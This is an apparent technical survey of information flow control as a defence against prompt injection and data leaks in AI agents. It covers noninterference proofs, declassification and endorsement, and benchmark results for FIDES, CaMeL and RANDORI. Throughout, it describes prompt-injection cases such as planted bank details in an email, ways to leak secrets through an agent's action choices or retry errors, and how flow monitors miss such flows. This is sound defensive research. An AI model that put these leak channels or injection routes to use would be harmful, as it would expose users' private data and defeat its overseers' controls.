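# Utility and usability costs of information flow control in AI agents

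## Proofs: tasks that strict noninterference makes impossible

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading email or making payments. Text that the agent reads may contain planted instructions that make it act for an attacker, which is called prompt injection. The agent may also send private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Information flow control is a way to prevent both. It attaches a label to each piece of data, showing who may read it and whether its source is trusted, and carries the labels along as the agent copies and combines the data. Before an action runs, a program called a monitor checks the labels against a set of rules. If the rules forbid the action, the monitor blocks it or shows the user an approval prompt. The drawback is that the rules also stop some legitimate tasks and interrupt others with prompts.

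Noninterference, the strictest goal of information flow control, requires that secret or untrusted inputs make no difference to protected outputs. An agent that met it would be immune to prompt injection, at least in its consequential actions (payments, deletions, sent messages and other tool calls with effects outside the conversation). However, a proof of a few lines shows, without any experiment, that such an agent would also be unable to do many ordinary tasks.

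### The definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea for shared computers. Their computer is a machine with states. Users issue commands, commands change the state, and each user sees some output. One group of users, H, does not interfere with another group, L, if L would have seen exactly the same outputs had H never typed anything. In symbols, adapted from Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*:

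out_L(w, c) = out_L(purge_H(w), c), for every history w and every next command c

Here w is the sequence of commands so far, purge_H(w) is that sequence with H's commands deleted, and out_L(w, c) is what L sees when c follows w. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, interprets the equation as an experiment in which someone in L types c, looks at the reply, and tries to learn something about what H did. The system is secure if no such experiment succeeds. Ryan points out that mathematicians use the same technique to show that a function does not depend on one of its variables.

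For secrecy, H holds the secrets and L is the outside world. The same equation applies to integrity, with H as the sources of untrusted data and L as the places where consequential actions take effect. Ryan likewise describes the Biba model, an early integrity policy, as a secrecy policy turned upside down.

Agents need one adjustment. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists the assumptions behind the original model, among them that the machine starts out with no sensitive information in it and that all information arrives through commands. An agent's mailbox is full before the user types a word. It is easier, then, to compare two possible states of the stored data, d and d′, with the user's request the same in both:

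Secrecy: if d and d′ agree on all public data, then public(d) = public(d′)

Integrity: if d and d′ agree on all trusted data, then actions(d) = actions(d′)

Public(d) is everything an outsider can observe of the agent's run on d, and actions(d) is the sequence of consequential actions the agent takes.

### The impossibility argument

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, supply the other half of the argument, a definition of what a task demands. A task consists of a user's query, a list of tools, and a set D of datastores that the agent might find when it starts. For each datastore d there is a set sol(d) of action sequences that solve the task. The task is data independent if at least one sequence lies in sol(d) for every d in D:

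⋂ sol(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise it is data dependent, meaning that no single sequence is correct for all data. The sequence includes tool calls and the final reply, but not queries to the language model. A planner (the part of the agent that chooses the next step) realizes the task if, for every d in D, the sequence it produces lies in sol(d).

Suppose several datastores agree on all trusted data and differ only in untrusted content, and no single sequence of consequential actions is right for all of them. A noninterfering planner takes the same consequential actions for every datastore, so it is wrong for at least one and does not realize the task. Even a language model that always made the best possible choice would fail, because noninterference prevents that choice from depending on the untrusted content that distinguishes the datastores.

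The argument needs a slightly stronger condition than data dependence as Costa and colleagues define it. A task can be data dependent merely because the agent must open different files or give the user a different answer, and they count replies to the user as inconsequential. The data the task depends on may also be trusted. Noninterference permits such tasks, but it rules out those in which untrusted content must determine which consequential action the agent takes.

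Whether a task violates integrity noninterference also depends on what counts as "the same action". FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, can keep a tool result in a hidden variable and pass it on by name without the planning model reading it. The errand "send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack" then consists of two calls, one that reads three emails and one that sends the variable holding them. The planner writes the same two calls whatever the emails contain, and only the delivered text differs. Forwarding mail therefore violates integrity noninterference if the comparison covers the delivered text, but not if it covers the calls as written, with variable names in place of contents. Costa and colleagues classify the errand as data independent, which makes sense only if the calls are compared as written, and the integrity cases below use the same comparison.

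Language models sample their output, so one inbox may lead to different actions on different runs. The equality of actions then has to become an equality of distributions:

Pr[actions(d) = a] = Pr[actions(d′) = a], for every action sequence a

Ryan sketches a condition of this kind. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that one holds for every program in a small language for writing agents. Their condition does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. Costa and colleagues avoid the issue in their formal guarantee by assuming a deterministic model.

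Randomness can give the agent some chance of success on every datastore, but it cannot guarantee success on all of them. Suppose no single sequence is right for all k datastores. Any sequence the agent draws is then right for at most k − 1 of them, so the k probabilities of success add up to at most k − 1, and the lowest is at most 1 − 1/k. For two datastores this bound is one half, which an agent could reach by tossing a coin to choose between a sequence that is right for one and a sequence that is right for the other.

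### Errands that fail for integrity

The standard example in Costa and colleagues is a request to read the latest emails and create a calendar event if someone asks for a meeting. Suppose one inbox contains a request to meet on Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie, and another contains only a newsletter. The agent should make one calendar call for the first inbox and none for the second. But anyone can send mail, so the emails are untrusted and the trusted data is the same in both cases. Strict noninterference therefore requires the agent to make the same calls for both inboxes, and it gets one of them wrong whether or not it creates an event. An ordinary agent solves the task by reading the mail, but then a stranger's message can affect the calendar as much as Alice's can. FIDES can let through only a yes or no on whether there is a request, which Costa and colleagues concede technically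 breaks their strict policy. The next section covers what such typed answers still guarantee.

In their TODO-list example, whether the agent can do the task depends on who can write to the list. The user asks the agent to "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". The task is clearly data dependent, because the items determine which tools the agent has to call. If only the user can add items, the list is trusted data and integrity noninterference allows the task. If colleagues can add items, or if the app turns incoming mail into items, the list becomes untrusted and the same request becomes impossible.

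Whether strict noninterference allows "Pay the bill in this file" depends on whether it compares tool calls only by name or also by the values passed to them. If the file holds a payee and an amount, one plan fits every bill: read the file, have a quarantined model (a language model without tools) extract the two values into hidden variables, and call the payment tool with those variables. The calls are the same by name for every bill, but the payee comes from the file, so someone who can edit the file can redirect the money. Costa and colleagues give a general policy that would refuse this payment because it requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted call, but the version they ran in their benchmark checks only the label on the call. Comparing calls by name therefore makes the task possible, but the guarantee no longer covers who gets paid, which is what a payer cares about most.

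If the file gives instructions instead, no fixed plan works. Costa and colleagues report that many banking tasks in their benchmark require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a transaction or updating the user's details. Once the planner has read the file, the context label (the combined label of everything it has read) becomes untrusted. Their policy allows calls like these only while the context is trusted, so it blocks the next one. They count these failures as intended.

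*Trident* (2026), a design for agents that must replan as they read, gives a fuller example. A manager forwards a caterer's email about a staff event, and the user asks the agent to do whatever the email asks, paying from the team account. The email contains an invoice and some other requests, and may also contain a planted line giving new bank details. A plan written before the agent opens the email blocks the theft but cannot finish the job. *Trident* sorts requests by how much they let the content determine what the agent does. A request to message Jane that the user will be fifteen minutes late leaves nothing to the content, while "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything to it. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always tell the user's intent from an attacker's for requests of the latter kind. This claim is stronger than the impossibility argument because it also applies to rules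 looser than strict noninterference.

### Errands that fail for secrecy

Suppose an outsider asks whether the user is free on Thursday at three, and the user tells the agent to answer. The calendar is private. If two possible calendars differ only in a medical appointment at that time, the correct reply is "busy" for one and "free" for the other. Noninterference requires the same reply for both because the outsider sees it, so the agent cannot answer correctly in both cases. Staying silent only when the user is busy does not help, since the outsider can also observe whether the agent replies.

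Hidden variables help greatly with integrity, but they don't help here. The agent can look up the slot, store the answer unread and send it by name. The planner never learns whether the user is free, but the outsider does. Strict secrecy forbids this errand, even though it is data independent under Costa and colleagues' definition, if handling a value only by name doesn't count as depending on it. A count of data-dependent tasks therefore misses errands whose purpose is to tell someone something private.

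One answer reveals very little, but sixteen such questions map out a working day in half-hour slots. Noninterference does not distinguish between the first question and the sixteenth.

The course notes *Information-flow Security* use password checking, the standard example, to show where noninterference is overly restrictive. The program compares a secret stored password with a guess from outside and reports success or failure. If the guess stays the same but the stored password changes to match it, the visible reply changes, so every login screen violates noninterference. With a four-digit code, a wrong guess rules out only one of ten thousand candidates, which is why people accept the leak and limit the number of attempts.

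Encryption also violates strict noninterference. Changing the plaintext changes the ciphertext sent over an open line, so the secret interferes with a public output. But if the cipher is strong and the keys are uncompromised, an eavesdropper learns nothing useful about the contents. Ryan concludes that noninterference is about causal influence, which can occur without significant information flow.

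### Why the cost is worse in practice

Costa and colleagues give another reason for calling noninterference "too restrictive" for agents. They write that enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding any call to a tool that may write to a public place after any call that may read a secret. For example, an agent that had read the payroll could not then publicly post the lunch menu.

Strictly, the definition does not forbid that, because the agent leaks nothing if it would have posted the same menu whatever the payroll contained. But a monitor that observes a single run cannot determine what the agent would have done with other data. The planning model has the payroll in its context, and its next output may depend on any part of that context, so a sound monitor must treat the output as dependent on the payroll. In an ordinary program this restriction is limited, because a branch that tests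 a secret ends and the code after it runs regardless. *Trident* observes that a replanning agent has no such end point. It chooses its next action after every observation, so every label it has encountered applies to all later actions, and the task stalls within a few steps. This build-up of restrictive labels until ordinary actions are blocked is called label creep.

Noninterference makes the meeting request and the free-or-busy reply impossible under any enforcement mechanism. The lunch menu task fails because of how noninterference is enforced, and a planner that keeps the payroll in a hidden variable can still post the menu. Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy, a weaker requirement that prevents direct copying of protected data but not inferences from which actions the agent took.

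### How many tasks are data dependent

Costa and colleagues went through the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace, and classified each by hand. They report percentages, from which the counts below follow. (The task numbers in their appendix differ from these by one here and there.)

| Environment | Tasks | Data independent | Data independent, given a quarantined model | Data dependent |
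|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 21 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 97 | 26 | 51 | 20 |

About a fifth of the tasks are data dependent, and most of these are in the banking and Slack suites (16 of 37 tasks, compared with 4 of 60 in workspace and travel). In a typical case from the travel suite, the agent must check a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above four.

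Twenty is only a rough count of the tasks that integrity noninterference excludes. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In some runs the model saw only the dates and amounts, which were labeled trusted. It changed the password because a large amount looked suspicious, without reading the untrusted subject lines. Costa and colleagues consider this a poor decision that happened to pass. It also shows that an agent can complete a data-dependent task if it can make the decision using trusted data. However, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if an attack in the benchmark targets it. The amounts were therefore labeled trusted, even though a stranger can send a transfer of any size at a real bank.

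A Slack task shows an error in the other direction. The agent had to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Channel names and message texts were hidden from the planner in variables, but it could see how many entries each list contained, so it picked the empty channel and completed the task. Anyone who can post messages can change which channel has the fewest, so untrusted behaviour determined where Alice was added. Noninterference rules out that influence just as it rules out the influence of a planted instruction.

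There is also no reason to think AgentDojo's tasks are representative of what people ask agents to do. Its designers wrote them to test prompt injection, and the classification is the judgement of a single team that was also evaluating its own defence. The classification does establish that data-dependent requests are common enough to matter in at least two kinds of work. The benchmark results show how many of these requests agents complete under looser rules.

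### Ways out

An agent can still violate noninterference when its whole plan, conditions included, is written in advance. Suppose the plan is to create an event if there is a meeting request and otherwise stop. The attacker's email still determines which branch runs, so actions(d) and actions(d′) still differ. Garby and colleagues give the equivalent for secrecy, a one-line program that emails an outsider if the account balance exceeds a threshold. The program is fixed before anyone looks at the balance, but whether it sends the email reveals whether the balance exceeds the threshold. CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes code before reading the data, blocks the email because the condition depends on a secret. This preserves secrecy but prevents the task from being completed. Rewriting the program so that the condition only sets a flag, which a later line tests, does not remove the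 flow. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's monitor can then miss the flow, because it raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes.

A variation puts the condition inside the tool. The agent always calls the calendar tool, which does nothing if the event details are blank. The sequence of tool names is now constant, but the calendar still changes with the email. A conditional plan is still useful because it confines the attacker to branches that someone else wrote. *Trident* makes this measurable by setting a budget for how much untrusted data can influence the planner. With a budget of zero, the attacker cannot change the sequence of actions, which is integrity noninterference again, and the agent does not handle the caterer's email.

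Strict noninterference does let the agent prepare drafts. The agent may write a proposed event to a holding area labelled untrusted, or a proposed "busy" to a drafts folder that only the user can read. Neither changes anything protected, so noninterference holds. But this completes only part of the task, since the event is not yet on the calendar and the outsider is still waiting. The draft also has to stay where it is, because a tentative event that makes the user look busy to colleagues is already an output. Ryan gives an old example of the same kind of leak: a user without clearance tries to create a file, the system refuses because a secret file of that name exists, and the refusal reveals that the secret file exists. The labels also have to stay on the drafts, or carrying out a request to "send my drafts" the next morning would violate noninterference.

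A person can supply the missing fact, but whether the agent is then noninterfering depends on how they supply it. If the user reads the email and types "create a meeting on Friday at three with Alice and Charlie", the agent is noninterfering, because the action follows from a trusted instruction and stays the same whatever the inbox contains. If the agent instead reads the email and proposes an event, and the user clicks "yes", noninterference fails. The same "yes" creates different events depending on the inbox, because the approval prompt lets the user stop an action but the untrusted data still determines which action is proposed.

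Even when the user types the instruction, the email still influences the agent through the user, who learned about the meeting from it and can also be fooled by a persuasive forgery. Rushby's report studies policies in which information may pass from one side to the other only through a designated intermediary, such as an officer who lowers the classification of documents, or the encryption unit in a network controller. The standard definition cannot express these policies, because if H may influence the officer and the officer may influence L, it has no useful way to forbid H from influencing L directly. Rushby adopts a modified definition, due to Haigh and Young, under which H's action may affect L only if the intermediary acts in between. The user who reads the email and then instructs the agent is such an intermediary. The modified property guarantees that information passes through the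 intermediary, but not that the intermediary judges well, which Rushby calls a separate problem. Similarly, *Trident*'s bound on the attacker's influence holds the user's review decisions fixed.

### Who needs it?

Computer security researchers were arguing about noninterference long before AI agents existed. In June 2001 Peter Ryan chaired a panel titled "Non-interference: who needs it?" at the IEEE Computer Security Foundations Workshop in Nova Scotia. IEEE (2001) lists the panelists as John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory, Jon Millen of SRI and Virgil Gligor of the University of Maryland. Price, who attended, writes in *14th Computer Security Foundations Workshop CSFW 2001* that the session was the most eagerly awaited of the meeting but turned out to be rather tame. Paul Syverson tried to raise objections, but nobody took them up. McLean summed up the mood with his position that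 people have to understand fundamental principles such as noninterference before they can analyse real systems properly.

That argument supports noninterference as a yardstick, but not as a rule for working systems. In lectures published the same year, Ryan himself writes that the complete absence of flow is typically "too strong for practical applications". He cites devices built only to pass data one way, which still need a small amount of return signalling to keep their buffers from overflowing.

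Ryan's remedy was to keep the form of the definition but change what it compares. The original requires L's view to be the same for all secrets. The revised version treats certain secrets as equivalent and requires the same view only within each class. For an encrypted line, messages of equal length are equivalent, so an observer may learn only the length. For a database that publishes statistics, two sets of records are equivalent if they yield the same figures. For the outsider's question, two calendars would be equivalent if they agree on whether Thursday at three is free. The definition then permits the honest reply and keeps the medical appointment private, but someone has to decide, for every task of this kind, which differences the outsider may see.

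## Proofs: what weaker flow guarantees still promise

An agent that books meetings from email, or tells an outsider whether its user is free, needs exceptions to noninterference. These exceptions are declassification, which relabels secret data so that more people may read it, and endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Each exception weakens the guarantee, and the value of the weaker guarantee depends on which attacks it still rules out.

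Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, ask four questions about any release of a secret: what information is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggest the same questions for endorsement. One of their example policies allows the release of at most four digits of a card number with each purchase. It limits what is released but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can pick them can request different digits each time and learn a full sixteen-digit number after four purchases.

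### Explicit secrecy

Explicit secrecy, the requirement Costa and colleagues chose for FIDES, rules out the direct copying of secrets. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed it in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) as a definition of what taint trackers achieve. Taint trackers mark sensitive data and follow the marks from one variable to the next. Many were in use at the time, but researchers had hardly examined what security they provided.

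When the agent runs on a datastore d₁, its steps together form a function g that turns one datastore into another. Explicit secrecy holds if, for every d₂ that agrees with d₁ on public data, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on public data. This definition applies the same steps to both datastores, whereas noninterference compares the run on d₁ with a new run on d₂, in which the agent might take different steps.

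Suppose the agent reads an employee's salary. If it emails the figure to an outsider, g copies a secret into a public place and the condition fails. Now suppose the agent sends the outsider one of two public web pages, depending on whether the salary is above 100,000. On any single run the step is "send this page", which has the same effect whatever the salary is, so the condition holds. But an outsider who knows the arrangement still learns whether the salary is above 100,000.

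In FIDES, text that the planner writes after reading a secret takes on the context label, so the confidentiality policy blocks sending it to people who aren't allowed to read the secret. A public value that the planner passes by name keeps its public label, so the agent can still send the lunch menu after the planner has read the payroll. The agent can also give the free-or-busy reply if it accepts or declines an invitation passed by name instead of writing a message.

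These leaks can be large. An agent that can send any of ten public items, one for each digit, can reveal a six-digit code in six messages. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because leaks through control can then be efficient. A planning model turns data into choices of action. However, an outsider still needs the agent to encode the data in its actions. If a separate rule keeps untrusted text from steering the planner, the outsider cannot set up such an encoding and has to rely on patterns in the agent's ordinary behaviour. Explicit secrecy does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

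Schoepe and colleagues prove that the cores of several popular taint trackers satisfy explicit secrecy, which prevents a program from leaking secrets by copying them. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a range of designs between tracking data alone and tracking control as well, in which stronger guarantees are less permissive. But explicit secrecy fails a sanity check that Sabelfeld and Sands propose, which is that a system with no declassifications should satisfy noninterference in full. Under explicit secrecy, an agent can leak secrets through its choices without anyone having granted an exception, so there is no list of exceptions to review.

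### Release only on trusted instructions

Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced in 2001, lets a system release secrets but doesn't let attackers influence what is released or whether it is released. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, gives the example of a program that copies a secret z to a public place if a switch x is on. An attacker who controls x can decide whether the release happens, and one who controls z can substitute a different secret, so the release is robust only if the attacker controls neither.

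Meyers (2019), in *Secure Typed Languages* (notes on a lecture by the same Andrew Myers, with his name misspelt), gives the condition as a formula:

if s[a] ≈ s′[a], then s[a′] ≈ s′[a′], for all s, s′, a and a′

Here s and s′ are two starting states, a and a′ are two attacks, s[a] is the run from s under attack a, and ≈ means that the outsider cannot tell the runs apart. The condition compares four runs, where noninterference compares two. For an agent, s and s′ could be two calendars, a an ordinary inbox, and a′ an inbox with a planted instruction. If the outsider cannot distinguish the calendars when the inbox is ordinary, the planted instruction must not let the outsider distinguish them. Myers and colleagues conclude that a reviewer only has to check that the releases are as intended when the attacker does nothing, without thinking through every possible attack.

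The rule allows "Send the sales figures to our accountant" because the user made the decision. It also allows the free-or-busy reply if the user names the outsider and the time. If the planner takes the time from the outsider's email, the outsider chooses which slot to learn about, so the release is not robust.

Costa and colleagues point out that dropping the confidentiality policy and keeping only the rule that consequential actions need a trusted context yields a form of robust declassification. The agent may then release secrets, but only on instructions that no untrusted data has influenced. They write that such releases "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption suits an ordinary program better than a language model, and they warn that models misread users and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. An agent that mistakenly sends the payroll to the wrong colleague,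 without any attacker's influence, still satisfies robust declassification. So does any other action beyond what the user asked for, as long as no attacker influenced it.

The released value needs protection as much as the decision to release it. Meyers describes an attack on a password checker in which the adversary overwrites the stored password with another secret and then submits guesses. The checker's responses then reveal information about a secret that nobody meant to release.

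### Answers in a fixed format

The yes or no that FIDES can let through for the meeting request is a fixed-format answer. The planner sets the type of such an answer in advance, such as yes or no or one item from a list, and the quarantined model has to answer in that form. The label records the answer's type and source, so a policy can let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted text.

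After the planner reads a "yes", a second query extracts the meeting's details into a hidden variable for the calendar tool. The same method can work for booking a hotel only if its rating is above four. Costa and colleagues found the feature unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks and left it out of the planner they benchmarked, so their results do not measure it.

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. But answers add up. A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in 2ᵏ ways, and a six-digit code has a million possible values:

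2¹⁹ = 524,288 < 1,000,000 < 1,048,576 = 2²⁰

The minimum number of answers needed to tell all the codes apart is twenty. The first question would be whether the code is at least 500,000, and each later question would halve the remaining range.

How fast a secret leaks also depends on which questions the attacker can ask. If the attacker can ask only whether the code equals a given guess, as at a login screen, finding it may take 999,999 questions. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that an equality test can in principle reveal everything about a secret, but much more slowly than publishing it would. A policy that limits the type of each answer but not the number of answers therefore limits how fast a secret can leak, but not how much of it can eventually leak.

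Errors also reveal information, so a yes-or-no query that can return an error has three outcomes and can carry up to 1.58 bits. Garby and colleagues found a channel of this kind in CaMeL. A secret can determine whether CaMeL's policy blocks a run, which reveals one bit. CaMeL's retry loop sits outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so repeated runs can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

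A fixed format limits how much information an answer can carry, but it does not ensure that the answer is true. The limit is calculated from the number of values the answer could take, which can be counted without reading the email. Whether "yes" is correct depends on the email's contents and on facts outside it, and the type check examines neither. An attacker who wants a false meeting in the calendar needs only one bit, and "yes" is a valid answer. Limiting the size of the answer also does not limit the damage, since one bit can decide whether a payment goes out. In the calendar example, the one-bit limit covers only the decision to create an event. The date and guests come from the hidden variable, so the email's author can set them to anything.

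Garby and colleagues show how to build the limit into an agent. The developer lists the permitted values in advance, and any answer outside the list stays untrusted. In their example, an agent sorts mail into fixed categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The sender can influence which category the agent picks but cannot write the subject line. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound for this construction, so log₂ n is a calculation, not one of their machine-checked results.

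### Approval of one exact call

An account number can't be limited to a short list of permitted values, so paying a new supplier requires a looser exception. The agent can show the user the complete call, including the tool, payee and amount, and run it if the user agrees. The agent can handle even the caterer's email this way, but it must prompt the user for each call that the rules would block.

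The remaining guarantee is that no blocked action runs unless the user has approved exactly that action, and that each approval admits at most one action. This holds only if the approval covers the call's actual values and ends with the call. When the prompt shows a call that sends "the contents of variable 3", the user is approving whatever the variable holds. If the system treats the context as trusted after the call, the user has in effect endorsed everything the planner had read.

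Approval does not make a release robust in Zdancewic and Myers's sense, because untrusted text can still influence which call the agent proposes. The attacker now tries to get the agent to make a proposal that looks ordinary, and an approved message can carry any amount of text. How well the protection works depends on whether people notice a wrong payee, which must be measured in controlled studies of people rather than proved.

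### Endorsing a document

The most detailed proofs about endorsement concern LLMbda, the language in which Garby and colleagues proved their noninterference theorem. The theorem extends to programs that have a model write code and then run it, and it assumes nothing about what the model writes. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that the observer may not see, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be their probabilities of ending in a visible outcome q. Runs that never finish have no outcome, so these probabilities may add up to less than one. The theorem states that some ω, also with a total of at most one, lies at or above both:

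μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q), for every visible outcome q

If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the programs' probabilities of not finishing. If each program fails to finish one time in ten, the probability of any visible event differs between the two by at most 0.1.

Garby and colleagues describe the guarantee as unconditional for plans that contain no endorsement. Even if an attacker fully controlled the model, its plan could act only through the tools, which check labels before doing anything sensitive. The guarantee therefore holds however the model behaves, but it still depends on the developer labelling the data sources correctly and putting the checks in place.

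An endorsement lets untrusted data past those checks, but under a variant of the theorem, secrets remain protected whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the agent endorses. This is because each label has separate parts for integrity and secrecy, and an endorsement changes only the integrity part.

Garby and colleagues also wrote an agent in LLMbda, called RANDORI, and ran it on AgentDojo's banking suite, which combines 16 user tasks with 9 attacks. RANDORI tests its plan on made-up data before running it on the real account, so it writes any endorsements before it reads untrusted text. Across three models and three repetitions, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both attacks passed through data that the plan had endorsed, and the rules block them without that endorsement.

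Endorsement also let RANDORI complete more tasks. Under Qwen3.7-plus, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs without attacks when endorsement was on and 30 when it was off. Under MiMo-v2.5, it succeeded in 31 and 26. The confidence intervals overlap widely because there were only 16 different tasks, but the cause of the improvement is clear, since three of the tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on it. Under GPT-5.2, RANDORI with endorsement succeeded in 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL succeeded in 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on.

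The security results are weaker evidence than a total of 1,296 runs would normally provide. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain, so the design blocks it without any flow rule. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs. CaMeL with its policies switched off also allowed only 5 successful attacks in 622 completed runs. When so few attacks succeed without the rules, a benchmark can show little of what the rules add, so the case for LLMbda's security rests mainly on its theorems.

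RANDORI endorses single values, such as an account number from a file. Such a value can be any string rather than one of n options, so no log₂ n limit applies. Garby and colleagues base trust in the value on the user's request, because someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to rely on that file.

Endorsing a whole document, so that the planner can read it as trusted, goes much further. The agent could then handle the caterer's email without any prompts, but it could also use the planted bank details, because everything the planner writes after reading the email counts as trusted, including further endorsements. In LLMbda, an endorsement normally has no effect inside code that derives from untrusted data, but this protection is lost once an earlier endorsement has relabelled the data. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse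 it again. RANDORI never endorses anything twice, so this restriction would have essentially no effect on it.

Endorsement can undermine robust declassification. If secrets may be released whenever the context is trusted, a document that the user has endorsed can also cause their release. LLMbda avoids this as long as its tools check the secrecy part of the label separately. Myers and colleagues address the problem with a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, which allows untrusted data a limited influence over releases. It treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything, regardless of its actual value. Sabelfeld and Sands show that, as a result, a permitted release that the program never reaches can hide a real leak elsewhere.

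### Standing exceptions

A standing exception, such as "always allow this tool" or "always trust files in this folder", applies to a whole class of actions until someone withdraws it. It makes every task in that class possible without prompts. The guarantee still covers everything outside the class, so most of it survives an exception for payments of up to £50 to the office's usual caterer, but "always allow email" removes it for all email. An attacker no longer has to trick anyone into approving an action and only has to find one that fits the exception. The reason for the exception can also stop being valid without anyone noticing, for example when a folder that only the user could write to is later opened to a whole team.

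Set against the four questions, the exceptions look like this:

| Exception | What may pass | Who decides | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrecy | Whatever an observer can infer from the agent's choices | Nobody in particular | Any choice of action | Any time |
| Robust declassification | Any secret | The user, through trusted instructions | Calls planned in a trusted context | While the context stays trusted |
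| Fixed-format answer | One of n listed values | The planner sets the list; untrusted text may sway the choice | The quarantined model's output | Each time the planner asks |
| Approval of one exact call | The full contents of that call | The person who answers the prompt | That call | Once |
| Endorsed document | Anything the document contains or leads the planner to do | Whoever endorses it | Every later step | The rest of the task |
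| Standing exception | Everything in the class | Whoever set it up | Every matching call | Until someone withdraws it |

Sabelfeld and Sands compare a release policy to a defended perimeter, which attackers enter at its weakest point. A fixed format tightly restricts what passes but only loosely restricts who can influence it, and robust declassification does the reverse. An agent that answers only yes or no, and only to questions from its user, combines the two rules and closes gaps that either would leave open alone.

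### Biased judgment

Even an agent with no exceptions at all can give its user a biased summary, ranking or review, because the user asked it to form a view of untrusted text. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submission that praises itself as the best work in its field may get too high a score, although the agent makes no forbidden call and sends nothing to the wrong place. They credit CaMeL with full protection of instructions and data flows, and with none against this kind of bias. The property they want in addition is judgment integrity:

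J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the document, J(q, d) is the agent's decision, and δ is any planted change that would not alter a correct reader's answer. Noninterference would require the same review for every paper, which would be useless. Judgment integrity requires the same review only for papers that differ in ways that don't matter, much as Ryan's revised definition requires the same view only within a class of equivalent secrets. But no label shows which changes matter. A monitor would have to identify which sentences bear on the paper's merit, and a monitor capable of that could write the review itself. It is also unclear how the definition treats lies, since a fabricated result may well change what a careful reader concludes.

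The exceptions already described do little about this. A score from one to ten carries at most 3.3 bits, but that is enough for an author who only wants a nine. A user who approves a purchase because the agent ranked the product first sees the exact call, but the ranking was already biased. Garby and colleagues report that the few attacks that remained in tests of four separate systems were similar, in that they depended on what the untrusted text meant. They consider these cases the limit of what flow rules can do.

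### When a guarantee has lost its meaning

One test of whether a flow policy with exceptions still guarantees anything is to name a flow, from a specific source to a specific destination, that it prevents whatever the model does. If nobody can name one, the policy may still be good practice, but it guarantees nothing.

In LLMbda, if a plan uses no endorsement, an account number from an untrusted file cannot reach the payment tool, even if an attacker controls the model. If endorsement may change every part of a label, including secrecy, Garby and colleagues call the remaining condition "vacuous". A system in which a model guesses the labels also provides no guarantee, however accurate its guesses are, because a wrong guess can let any flow through.

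Explicit secrecy is harder to classify. It prevents a named flow, the agent copying a salary to an outsider, but the agent can still convey the salary through a long enough series of choices. If "flow" includes information that arrives by any route, explicit secrecy rules out no flow for an agent that can take unlimited actions. The test must therefore specify an amount, such as "no more than twenty bits a day".

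The guarantee also has to apply to runs in which the agent uses the exception. Sabelfeld and Sands show why with a deliberately naive policy, which counts a program as secure if, for any two of its runs, either the outsider can't tell them apart or one of them performs a declassification. This policy is strict as long as the program releases nothing, but a single permitted release, however trivial, makes it allow every other leak. It therefore fails one of their four sanity checks, but it passes the other three, including the one that explicit secrecy fails.

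The test is easy to pass, however. A policy that only blocks payments to one closed account passes because it rules out a flow, but it protects nobody. The test shows whether a policy guarantees anything, but the people who rely on the agent have to decide which flows the policy needs to exclude.

People who run agents may argue that limited exceptions with a record of each use are worth having even where little can be proved, and there is support for this view. Myers and colleagues argue that a complete release policy is hard to state and harder to verify, so enforcing the most important parts is reasonable. Garby and colleagues want endorsements to be explicit so that a reviewer can find them. When a system lets short answers through silently, nobody can tell on a given run whether a value was the intended exception or a leak. The justification for an exception also often lies outside the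 program. Meyers gives the example of Battleship, where each player's program must accept any legal move from an untrusted opponent because the rules require it.

A record helps only after the event, though, and only if someone reads it, whereas an enforced limit prevents some flows altogether. If an exception allows ten payments a day of up to £50 each, to any payee, and the payment tool itself enforces both limits, an attacker who completely controls the model can take at most £500 a day through the exception. Because any flow beyond that is impossible, the exception passes the test even if all ten payments go to the wrong people.

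## Simulations: how restrictive labels spread through a system of agents

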